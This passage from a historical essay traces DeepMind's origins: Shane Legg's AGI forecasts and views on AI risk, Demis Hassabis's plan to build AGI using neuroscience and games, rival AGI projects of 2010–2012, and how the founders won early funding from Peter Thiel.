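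He gave the most space to simulating the brain. An engineer who correctly copied and connected the brain's basic units would not need to understand the whole. The task might also be smaller than it looks, because the neocortex, the sheet of tissue that does most of the brain's perceiving and planning, has much the same layered structure everywhere. When researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the hearing area and vice versa, each area learned to process what it received. This suggests that the whole neocortex may use one general learning method.

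A rough estimate put the computing power required at 10^16 operations a second, since the human cortex has about 10^14 connections between nerve cells and the cells can fire about 100 times a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 managed 10^15. Legg reckoned that if the estimate was 100 times too low, a powerful enough machine was about ten years away. The estimate counted each signal across a connection as one operation. Legg reported that researchers who study the molecules of nerve cells tended to think the true figure was much higher, while some theorists thought it might be lower.

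Legg never gave a yes or no answer on whether to build such machines at all. He wrote that they could bring great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He argued that it would be too late to start debating the moral questions once the machines were close, because such questions take a long time to settle, and people had debated even racial and gender equality for centuries. He called the Singularity Institute "perhaps the premier organisation" working on the problem, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The institute, in turn, had put one of Hutter's papers on its core reading list, and a doctoral student associated with it was looking into whether AIXI could help in studying safety.

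The chapter makes a reasonable case for thinking ahead but gives little idea of what to think about. Legg ended by observing that power is neither good nor evil and "amplifies intention". He did not explain there how a machine built with good intentions could still cause a disaster, the problem Friendly AI was supposed to solve.

### The Halloween scenario

Legg was more specific in public. On 31 October 2009 he gave a free two-hour talk on machine superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. The UK Transhumanist Association organised it, and estropico advertised it on the Extropians' mailing list in *ExtroBritannia* (2009). Two days after the talk, David Wood described it in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009), concentrating on the last of its 43 slides.

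On that slide, Legg described the early 2020s. He assumed that desktop computers would by then perform 10^15 operations a second, that AI researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks, and that neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain. Those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop, and a program close to human level might suddenly far exceed it. Legg's final point was that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

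Wood saw no good solution. He thought that moving researchers from AGI to Friendly AI would be very hard, because independent groups were working in many countries, and that relying on AGI to arrive late was reckless. One of his readers suggested that people would probably have to understand AGI before they could work out how to make it friendly, and that by then it might be too late.

Legg also raised these ideas outside enthusiast circles. He gave a talk on the singularity to his colleagues at UCL's Gatsby Unit, and his abstract for a March 2010 Oxford seminar, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (Oxford Martin School, 2010), used the term "artificial general intelligence".

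### "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

In June 2011, nine months after DeepMind's incorporation, LessWrong published Legg's answers to questions that a contributor to the site was emailing to AI experts. The introduction described him as an AIXI researcher and did not mention the company.

When asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, Legg said that much depended on the period in question. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that AI had been done badly, so the figures are not his estimate of the overall chance that AI would kill everyone. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently.

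AI was nevertheless his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He did not expect a human-level machine to make itself superintelligent straight away. He thought its builders would probably scale it up first, and that it would be likely to improve itself only after that. The self-improvement might be very fast, or it might stall because each gain in intelligence required more computing power than the last.

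The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem much like the one Wood's reader had raised. He thought abstract analysis of a human-level machine's safety would be very shaky until researchers agreed on what intelligence was and how such a machine would work, but that some theoretical questions were still worth studying. His answer fits the plan in his 2009 blog post. It also suited his position, since he had just started a company to build AGI.

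Legg thought that too few people were aware of the danger, but he was uneasy about raising awareness. He thought that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. In a May 2011 phone call, Jaan Tallinn, who joined DeepMind's board at the end of that year, also said that the AI developers he talked to did not necessarily know about these issues (edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He credited the Singularity Institute with first bringing them to his attention.

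The last question was what achievement would convince Legg that human-level AI was no more than five years away. He said human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn to play a very wide range of games from what it perceived, and transfer its understanding from one game to another.

### Human-level machines by 2028?

Since 1999, Legg had been predicting that human-level AI would arrive in about 2025. At the end of 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he turned that guess into a probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, but the mean was 2028 because he allowed for the chance that AGI would arrive in the 2030s.

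| Date of forecast | What Legg expected |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Roughly human-level AI in about 2025 |
| End of 2009 | Most likely year 2025, average 2028; a 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036 |
| June 2011 | A 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050 |
| End of 2011 | Most likely year 2025, average 2028; an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years |
| October 2023 | A 50% chance by 2028 |
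| December 2025 | A 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later |

Legg began his forecast with computing power, plotting the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years. He saw exponential growth, though sceptics had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that it could not last another decade. He expected about 10^18 operations a second by 2020, 100 times his estimate for the brain, and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power would then probably no longer be the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help with that too, since researchers could test more ideas and use less efficient algorithms.

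He based his view of the algorithms on what he was learning at the Gatsby Unit. Leading experts told him that they already had a pretty good idea of how the brain learns from reward and would understand it within ten years. The cortex was much harder. He guessed that neuroscientists would help little with it for at least five years, but that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten.

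In the comments, Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk, questioned Legg's confidence. He asked how Legg could be 90 per cent sure of an 18-year window if equally clever people with similar knowledge expected very different dates. He named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as an expert who strongly disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together. Those he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he admitted that they were probably a biased sample. He wrote of Tenenbaum, "Let's hope that he's right."

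Shulman had a point, because Legg's dates were early even among AGI enthusiasts. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a poll of 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference. Their median date for an even chance of AI passing a Turing test was 2040. Legg's answers in 2011 suggest that he had become less certain. He had earlier given a 90 per cent chance to a range of dates, but these answers left at least a 20 per cent chance of a date outside it. At the end of that year, though, he called his prediction unchanged.

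Legg's hardware forecast was close. The fastest supercomputer of 2020 reached a little under half of 10^18 operations a second on the standard test, and the first machine to pass 10^18 did so in 2022. The proto-AGI was also late. Legg had described a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, separate programs could do most of these things, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato came near the description in 2022. It was a single network that could play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and control a robot arm.

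Legg has kept to 2028 as his date for human-level AI. He repeated it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. He gave his latest version in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and full AGI as one that can achieve everything human minds can, including new scientific theories and symphonies.

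By Legg's own account, his most likely year passed without AGI. The 2028 date could still prove right, and in December 2026 it looks far more plausible than it did to his critics in 2009. AI systems now carry out long professional tasks in software and have solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. They have done some of what Legg expected of full AGI but remain unreliable at some more ordinary work, so progress may not follow the order he expected.

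The forecast will be difficult to score. Legg did not say in 2009 exactly what he meant by "roughly human level", and the word "minimal" came later and may make the date easier to meet. He also joked in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. But someone choosing dates at random in 1999 would have been unlikely to come this close, and Legg's forecast was more than a decade closer than that of the typical guest at the 2009 conference. As a co-founder of DeepMind, he also had an unusual chance to make his prediction come true.

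### Hassabis and Suleyman

Hassabis left no comparable record of forecasts and warnings from these years. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". The passage appears in *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of the book. Mallaby adds that Hassabis shared the assumption that AI would be safest if a single project reached superintelligence first, and sometimes talked of gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build it.

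On that point Hassabis was closer than Legg to the Singularity Institute's plan as Legg had described it in 2009. But Mallaby does not date these conversations in the passage, so they may be better evidence about DeepMind's later years than about 2010. Hassabis also had other reasons to want AGI. In the reviewer's reading of the book, he thought of himself as a pure scientist who wanted to understand reality better than Newton or Einstein had. He also identified with Ender Wiggin, the boy on whom humanity's fate depends in a science fiction novel.

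Suleyman's concerns about AI were more political. The reviewer credits him with a consistent focus on AI's risks and calls him the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. In his own later book, he worried that AI would eliminate so many jobs that tax revenue would collapse. This evidence dates from after the company's founding, but it is consistent with his earlier work on human rights and conflict resolution.

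### San Francisco, August 2010

Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, about six weeks before DeepMind was incorporated. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) had announced the summit for 14 and 15 August. Legg talked about measuring intelligence, and Hassabis talked about ways of building AGI with neuroscience as a guide.

A magazine account of Hassabis's talk, on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website, says he walked to the podium like a man controlling his nerves. He began to say that he would discuss approaches to building something, paused, and then said "AGI". The writer suggests he had just realised he was saying his ambition out loud, but ordinary stage fright would explain the pause equally well.

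The invitation is weak evidence that Hassabis belonged to the movement, because the Summits regularly invited established scientists from outside it to speak. The founders also had a practical reason to attend, since they hoped to meet Peter Thiel, who supported the institute. Accounts of who introduced them to him come from later recollections.

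## How did the founders plan to build general intelligence?

The founders planned to build a program that would learn nearly everything for itself. They wanted to use neuroscience to decide what kind of learner to build, and games to train and test it. Few documents of the time describe the plan. The main ones are accounts of a talk that Demis Hassabis gave in August 2010, an interview from two days earlier, Shane Legg's blog, and a short essay that Hassabis wrote for *Nature* in 2012. Together with the founders' later statements, they yield six claims:

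- Intelligence is one problem, and a single research programme can solve it.
- Programs that learn will beat programs whose knowledge people write by hand.
- The brain shows which abilities a general intelligence needs.
- Games are cheap and varied tests that come with a score.
- A company with one aim can get there faster than a university.
- Once people have solved intelligence, they can apply it to almost any other problem.

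Before or soon after they started the company, Hassabis and Legg argued publicly for learning and for studying the brain as ways to build general intelligence. It is harder to establish when they settled on the rest of their plan.

### A middle path

Hassabis gave his talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. A LessWrong post, *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), lists it as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Systems neuroscience is the study of how whole circuits and regions of the brain produce abilities such as memory and sight. Hodson, who gives the fullest account of the talk in the 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, writes that the opening slide showed the DeepMind name and logo for the first time in public. The founders were therefore using the name before the company legally existed.

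Hassabis told the audience that scientists had tried two routes to AGI. In symbolic AI, researchers tried to write down all the rules a thinking system would need. Hassabis thought the mind was too subtle for that. Other researchers were trying to copy the brain's physical networks in a computer. He compared the size of that job to mapping every star in the universe, and thought it focused on the wrong level, like studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works.

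He proposed looking for the brain's algorithms, the methods by which it processes information, and ignoring the cells that carry them out. Excel can add a column of figures by starting at zero and adding each number in turn. Anyone who knows that method can use it with pencil and paper, or program it into a different chip, without seeing a diagram of the original chip's transistors.

In the interview before the talk (The Kurzweil Library, *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, 2010), Hassabis said that copying the brain's wiring was at least 50 years away from producing AGI. He added that a machine might carry out the brain's algorithms quite differently, because silicon has different constraints. He admired HMAX, a vision program by Tomaso Poggio of MIT. It alternates layers that detect patterns with layers that keep only the strongest match in each area, so it can still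 recognise an object that has moved a little. Poggio based the layers on studies of vision in the brain but did not simulate nerve cells in detail.

Hassabis pointed out a large gap in the plan. Nobody had a good algorithm for getting from an image to an abstract idea, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He hoped that experiments at UCL, from brain scans to recordings of single cells, would show how the brain does it. A blogger who followed the brain-inspired AI company Numenta watched the talk that December and noticed the same gap, but doubted that perception and abstract thought were so different. HTM Watch's *Singularity Summit speech by Demis Hassabis* (2010) suggested that if each layer of a network forms more abstract patterns than the one below, ideas such as love or anger might emerge from enough layers and experience.

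### Hints from the brain

*Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, published in *Nature* in February 2012, presented the views of four scientists, including Brooks and Hassabis, on AI and the brain. The journal introduced Hassabis as a UCL neuroscientist and did not mention DeepMind, which was by then more than a year old. Hassabis wrote that discoveries about the brain could help AI by suggesting new algorithms and by showing that an existing algorithm was a plausible part of a general intelligence.

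Reinforcement learning was the founders' best example of an existing algorithm that neuroscience supported. Legg recalled in the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that many people had told him it had nothing to do with AGI. But the brain uses a version of it called temporal difference learning, in which the learner corrects each estimate by comparing it with the next one. The agent in the four-square corridor learned to reach the prize this way. Peter Dayan, Legg's supervisor at UCL's Gatsby Unit, had helped to show that brain cells that release dopamine behave much as this method predicts. They respond at first to an unexpected reward, but once an animal has learned that a signal comes before the reward, they respond to the signal instead.

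Legg thought that the range of designs a researcher had to search shrank exponentially with each such hint. If every hint ruled out half of the remaining designs, ten hints would leave about one in a thousand. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, 2017) similarly argues that the number of possible designs is vast, that probably very few of them work, and that the human brain is the only proof that any does.

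Taking hints from the brain only works if researchers read them correctly, and some features of the brain may have little to do with intelligence. Amnon Shashua, another of the *Nature* contributors and a founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, pointed out that signals travel 100,000 to a million times more slowly in the brain than in a modern processor. The brain makes up for this by working in many parallel layers, while a computer can rely on large memory and brute-force search. Shashua still agreed with Hassabis that understanding the brain's algorithms would greatly speed up progress in AI.

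Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, objected more basically that scientists had spent 70 years modelling the brain as a computer and now wanted to model computers on the brain. He called this an intellectual cul-de-sac. If he was right, the ideas Hassabis hoped to find in the brain came from scientists' own models of it. Temporal difference learning is some evidence against this, because computer scientists developed the method before neuroscientists found its pattern in dopamine cells.

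### Memory, imagination and sleep

Hassabis's research gave him a reason to put memory near the centre of the plan. He, Kumaran and colleagues had tested people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain (*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, 2007). *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* explains that these patients mainly struggled to fit what they imagined into one coherent space. A patient asked to picture a beach might mention sand and sky but be unable to place them in a single scene. Hassabis's group suggested that memory, imagination and navigation all depend on the ability to construct scenes. Other researchers thought that people imagine the future by recombining details of past events.

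This matters for AI because an agent that can build new situations out of old experiences could try out an action in imagination before taking it. In his talk, Hassabis also described studies showing that the brain replays experiences during sleep and learns general principles from them. He said that AI researchers should build systems that do the same. DeepMind's Atari program later learned by replaying stored experiences. But other researchers had trained programs this way since the early 1990s, so neuroscience gave DeepMind a reason to use the technique but was not its source.

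The science was less settled than the talk suggests. In September 2010, the month DeepMind was incorporated, *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) described two patients who had each lost half the volume of both hippocampi but could still imagine new scenes. The remaining hippocampal tissue was active when the researchers scanned them, so it may have made this possible. Hodson reports that an Australian team questioned the findings of Hassabis's doctorate again in 2018. An engineer could still give a program both memory and imagination, but these studies show how uncertain the hints from neuroscience could be, even in the area Hassabis knew best.

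### Why a learner should play games

Hassabis's case against hand-written knowledge rested largely on the grounding problem. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Hassabis describes AI systems of the 1990s that had large databases of statements such as "A dog has legs". These systems could not connect the word "legs" with the right pixels when shown a real dog. In 2012 he wrote that understanding how the brain forms concepts from perception would let researchers tie a machine's symbols to what it senses. His argument suggested that a machine would have to experience a world, through a robot's body or inside a simulation.

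Games were convenient simulations. Hodson writes that Hassabis had wondered since his chess-playing childhood whether a computer could learn from experience as he had, and that he saw games as a better place for this than the real world. A game is closed off from outside interference and can run faster than real time. A program can lose a thousand games in an afternoon without damage, while a robot that keeps falling downstairs needs repairs. The game's score serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. An agent that does well at many different games also comes closer to universal intelligence, Legg's formal measure, than one that masters a single game.

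The score is also the main weakness of games as a test. Few real problems come with a score, so someone has to decide what should count as success, a question DeepMind could put off by using games. Legg had found the same difficulty in his own definition of intelligence, which assumes that rewards come from outside the agent.

Legg's measure treats intelligence as a single quantity, but that does not mean a single method can produce it. At the end of 2009, he described the brain as having layers that formed increasingly abstract patterns, separate control of precisely timed movement, a system for learning from reward, and mechanisms for handling uncertainty and keeping track of context. He hoped to use methods such as deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, in place of the cortex. So when the founders spoke of one problem, they seem to have meant building one agent from a few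 general learning systems, with no separate program for each task.

### A company instead of a university

Few sources from 2010 explain why the founders chose to start a company. The abstract for Hassabis's talk *General Artificial Intelligence* (UCL ELLIS, 2014), from a few months after the sale to Google, described DeepMind as "a unique environment for long-term ambitious research to flourish in". It credited DeepMind's progress to a team that combined deep learning, reinforcement learning and systems neuroscience. In a university, specialists in these fields would usually work in different groups, each with its own grants and papers. People who joined a company founded to build AGI also had less reason than academics to hide their interest in it.

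Universities still produced many of the ideas. The network that convinced much of the field in 2012 that deep learning worked came from the University of Toronto, and reinforcement learning had developed over decades in academic laboratories. DeepMind's results support only the narrower claim that a company can bring such ideas and people together in one large project more easily than a university can. Hodson found that DeepMind's staff valued their freedom from academic pressures, but that some complained that papers had to pass through several layers of internal approval.

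### "Solve intelligence"

DeepMind's best-known slogan describes a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told a Stanford audience in June 2026 that he had pitched this business plan to investors in 2010, and that people had been quite confused by it (McDowell 2026). Hodson also writes that the mission statement was the same in 2010 as in 2019, but cites no document from the time.

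Neither the 2010 interview nor the 2012 essay contains the slogan, but the idea had appeared in print by May 2015. 33rd Square's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported a talk in which Hassabis argued that people must solve intelligence before they can find the theory of everything. The London Review of Books (2016) quoted both steps and attributed them to Hassabis. The wording varied, and in a December 2019 essay for DeepMind he described the mission as answering the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". He may well have used the slogan privately from the start, since it fits his stated aims, but the evidence that he used it in 2010 comes from people's memories.

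The claim that the founders gave themselves 20 years appears in a later account. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Hassabis as saying in 2026 that they were "pretty much on track" with a prediction Legg had made in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years. Legg's blog post at the end of 2009 gave a similar estimate, with an average date of 2028. But that was a personal forecast, made before the company existed, and it doesn't show that the founders had agreed on a schedule. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis gave an estimate close to Legg's, saying AGI could arrive within four years or even sooner.

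### Rival bets, 2010–2012

Several other groups were working towards general intelligence, or towards methods that might lead to it.

| Project | Main idea | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCog | People design the overall structure of a mind, and separate modules for reasoning, learning and attention share one store of knowledge | Its developers later began to rebuild it as OpenCog Hyperon; it has not matched the results of large neural networks |
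| Blue Brain, in Lausanne | Simulate brain tissue in biological detail | In 2015 it simulated about 31,000 nerve cells from a rat |
| Numenta | Build software closely modelled on the anatomy of the cortex | It continued as a small research company |
| Vicarious | Build vision systems inspired by the cortex that learn from few examples | Alphabet bought it in 2022 |
| Google Brain | Train very large neural networks on very large amounts of data | It invented the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and merged with DeepMind in 2023 |

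OpenCog was the project closest to Legg personally, because he had once worked for its designer, Ben Goertzel (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ben Goertzel*, 2020). Goertzel did not want to write every fact by hand, and OpenCog included programs that learn. He planned to use Itamar Arel's deep learning system for perception in a childlike robot. His plan differed from DeepMind's in how much of the mind's structure people would design in advance.

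Numenta looked much more like DeepMind. Its founder, Jeff Hawkins, also wanted to implement the brain's methods in software, and the blog HTM Watch thought Hassabis was describing Numenta's approach. But Hawkins followed the brain's anatomy more closely. In December 2010 he said that no other machine learning model matched the real cortex nearly as deeply as Numenta's. HTM Watch also reported that the company's new algorithms were too demanding for ordinary processors. Graphics chips had not helped much, so Numenta was considering custom hardware. A year earlier, Legg had noted that less powerful versions of the latest graphics chips made large deep belief networks learn about 100 times faster. Because DeepMind's founders were willing to depart from the brain's physical design, they could use whatever methods suited the available chips.

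Google Brain had the most computing power and the least interest in imitating the brain. In 2012 its researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on 10 million images from YouTube videos. The images had no labels, but one of the network's units came to respond strongly to cats' faces. The network only processed images, while DeepMind wanted an agent that acted and learned from the consequences. At the time, nobody could have known whether building such an agent mattered more than training at large scale.

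### What happened to the plan

Programs that learn have largely outperformed those that rely on hand-written knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, began by learning from human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) only by playing against itself, and became stronger than any earlier program at all three. The same method worked for every game, but AlphaZero had to be trained separately for each one. A later version, MuZero, learned without being given the rules, and Google DeepMind has also used it to compress YouTube videos.

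DeepMind began applying its methods to other problems long before it had solved intelligence. Its program AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known protein structures and, over a year, predicted the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discuss how DeepMind chooses such problems. It looks for ones with a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Protein folding and games like Go have all three, but macroeconomics, which Hassabis once listed among the subjects AGI would master, has no objective that everyone accepts.

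The London Review of Books reported in 2016 that an almost completely generic DeepMind algorithm had cut a Google data centre's electricity bill by up to 40 per cent. But insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown, and that Google had been using algorithms to run its data centres efficiently long before DeepMind existed.

Large language models fit the plan badly. They get most of their knowledge by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, without a body, a game or, at first, any reward. By the reasoning behind the grounding problem, they should have learned how words relate to one another but very little about the world. Hassabis told Mallaby that this was the first thing he had misjudged, and that language is "more inherently grounded than we thought". He suggested that the human testers who give the models feedback pass on some of their own experience.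 That can be only part of the explanation, because the models learn most of what they know before the testers see them, from writing that already records a great deal of human experience.

The models did support the founders' bet on general learning methods, since nobody wrote their knowledge as rules. But according to *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's book, DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much AI would improve with larger networks and more data, and fell behind for a while. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed the work of OpenAI, a rival laboratory founded in 2015, as brute force without intelligence. Legg's 2009 post had similarly emphasized finding the right algorithms.

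The brain has proved more useful to AI researchers as a list of abilities than as a source of methods. Google Brain's researchers developed the transformer to translate text, without first needing to find out how the brain turns perception into concepts. On that point, the Numenta blogger's guess has held up better than Hassabis's plan for experiments. Hassabis still defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He now expects large pretrained models to form its backbone, though it may need a few more breakthroughs. In 2026 he listed better memory and the ability to keep learning among the things still missing, using the human brain as his reference for both.

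Learning from experience has come back into favour. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to improve language models on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check and score the answers. David Silver, a friend of Hassabis from Cambridge, advised DeepMind from 2010, worked there full-time from 2013 and led the AlphaGo project. In 2025 he and Richard Sutton, his former doctoral supervisor, argued that useful human data was running out and that future agents would have to learn mainly from their own experience. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion that April at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Its investors are backing an idea close to DeepMind's original one with far more money than DeepMind's first investors put in, and they have AlphaZero as evidence that it can work, at least in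 games.

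## How did the founders pitch AGI to investors?

The founders asked investors to pay for years of research towards AGI, with nothing to sell in the meantime. Venture capitalists usually want to see a product, or at least some customers, before they invest. Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, and his Californian firm, Founders Fund, were the first to put in a large sum. Demis Hassabis reached Thiel around the Singularity Summit of August 2010, helped by an introduction and a remark about chess.

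### A business plan with two steps

Most of what is known about the 2010 business plan comes from Hassabis's memory. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said the plan was literally the two steps in DeepMind's slogan. By "everything else" he had meant science and medicine, which did not identify for investors who would pay.

This account of the plan mentions neither a product nor revenue. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Hassabis was exasperated when partners at Founders Fund later asked whether there would be a product. He thought AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete, so anyone who asked about a particular one had not understood what AGI meant. That is a fair reply if AGI arrives, but it gave investors nothing to check before then. The only known mention of commercial uses is on the company's later website.

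The plan may not have given a date for AGI. In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, transcribed in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis described the founders' 20-year forecast but did not say whether they showed it to investors. Investors could have found similar dates on Shane Legg's blog.

The plan risked failure, but it also risked success that produced a dangerous machine. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history of the rivalries behind modern AI, reports that the founders thought their understanding of the dangers made them uniquely able to protect the world. Mustafa Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the goal was to reduce the technology's harms without stopping or pausing its development. It is unclear how much of this the founders told investors in 2010. Thiel would have needed little explanation, since he already supported the Singularity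 Institute.

### The investors who said no

"Finding initial funding for this was very hard," Hassabis recalled, as quoted in Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an angel investor's blog. The post says he pitched to countless investors and nearly all refused. McDowell mentions only a few, which is easier to believe because Hassabis told the Stanford audience that Britain did not have many venture capitalists to ask. In these accounts, Hassabis does not name anyone who turned him down, and the only reaction he describes is confusion.

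In the late 1990s, when Hassabis was raising money for his games studio, Elixir, a London venture capitalist took him to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader instead of investing. Mallaby told the story at the launch of his book, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. It is some evidence of what British venture capital was like at the time, but not of how investors received DeepMind more than ten years later.

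An angel investor who looks at a couple of thousand start-ups a year writes in the Tremendous post that he would have passed too, because DeepMind had no product, no revenue and no path to any, and its founder had no experience. These are one investor's guesses, made 16 years later, and he is wrong about the founder's experience. Hassabis had run Elixir for about seven years, although an investor who knew how Elixir had ended might have been even more worried.

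Elixir's history also shows why a good pitch from Hassabis was poor evidence that a project would succeed. He was so persuasive that his colleagues called him the Jedi. According to Mallaby, when a demonstration of the studio's game crashed at the industry's biggest festival, Hassabis told such a good story about the game that it was funded anyway. In *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis blames part of the studio's failure on his persuasiveness, saying that it is possible to "over-inspire people". His engineers had stopped telling him what they could not do. In 2010 he had an even more ambitious story and no demonstration, so investors had to judge the idea largely by their impression of him.

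### Why a fund could take the bet and a bank could not

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an investor pays £1 million for shares that have a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth £100 million and a 95 per cent chance of becoming worthless. The expected value of the shares is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, which is 0.05 × £100 million, or £5 million. On average, the investor gets back five times the stake.

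Suppose a bank lends the same company £1 million for a year at 10 per cent interest. The bank receives £1.1 million if the company succeeds, however much the company is worth, and nothing if it fails. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the expected repayment is 0.05 × £1.1 million, or £55,000, so the bank would lose £945,000 on average. To break even, it would need a repayment probability of about 91 per cent.

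The fund has to survive its failures. With 20 separate bets like this one, there is still a 36 per cent chance that all of them fail, and with 50 the chance is 8 per cent. But a shareholder can lose no more than the original stake in each company, and a single success can pay for many losses. Thiel knew this from his $500,000 investment in Facebook in 2004, which had brought him more than $1 billion in cash by 2014, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy*.

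The weak point in the calculation is the 5 per cent chance of success. At a return of a hundred times the stake, the bet makes money on average if that chance is above 1 per cent. An investor who thinks it is 5 per cent should be eager to buy, but one who thinks it is half a per cent should expect to lose half the money on average. In 2010 nobody had a reliable way to tell which investor was right, or whether the chance had gone up a year later. Legg had a precise definition of intelligence, but no computer could calculate an agent's score under it, and the company had no rising sales to show as evidence of progress.

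This helps to explain why the founders wanted a backer who already took AGI seriously. An investor who was sure AGI was impossible would have put the chance of success at zero, so no promised return could have justified investing. Changing that investor's mind would have taken a long argument about brains, computers and algorithms before the founders could discuss the company.

The other difficulty was time, because venture funds typically have to return money to their own investors within about ten years, and Legg's most likely date for human-level AI was 2025. By that forecast, a fund that bought shares in 2010 would probably have to sell them before AGI existed. It could still make a profit if DeepMind made enough progress to convince a later buyer that AGI was coming.

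### One minute with Peter Thiel

Thiel was an obvious person to approach because he funded the Singularity Summit, according to LittleSis, an online database of ties between powerful people. Metz and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute introduced Hassabis to him. Legg had been part of Yudkowsky's circles for years, so the connection may well have come through Legg.

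Hassabis had found out that Thiel played chess, and opened with that instead of the company. He told Thiel that the tension between the bishop and the knight was what made chess so remarkable. Players usually value each piece at about three pawns, but a bishop can cross the board in one move while staying on squares of one colour, whereas a knight can reach every square but only in short jumps. Thiel was interested enough to invite him back for a proper talk.

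The accounts match on this point but differ in the details. Besides Metz and colleagues and Mallaby's talk, they include Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) and an interview Hassabis gave to *The Sunday Times*, which survives in a press report copied to Coggle, a diagram-sharing site.

| Account | Where Hassabis brought up chess | Time he spent preparing | What followed |
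|---|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues | A cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house, with a chessboard in the living room | A year | The founders made their pitch |
| *The Sunday Times*, via Coggle | Thiel's Californian mansion, after the Summit, with hundreds of people there | Months | Not given |
| Mallaby, at the Council on Foreign Relations | The Summit | Not given | The real pitch, at Thiel's house the next day |
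| Business Insider | A party at Thiel's home | A year | A meeting with all three founders the next day |

Retelling could explain the differences between these accounts. Most likely, Hassabis met Thiel at a party at Thiel's house on the weekend of the Summit and came back the next day to pitch. The account of their chess conversation seems to come from Hassabis. The press versions quote him, and Mallaby interviewed him for more than 30 hours. Thiel also spoke to Mallaby, but the remark of his that Mallaby passed on to Ferriss is about Hassabis's character and does not mention chess.

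Hassabis probably overstates the odds against him. He told *The Sunday Times* that he had "literally one minute" with Thiel, at an event where "everyone and their dog" was pitching something. But he and Legg were both speakers at the Summit, and if Metz and colleagues are right, one of its organisers introduced him. Few others pitching there can have had those advantages. The chess remark may have made Thiel curious, but the founders' ties to the singularity movement had already done much to help them reach him.

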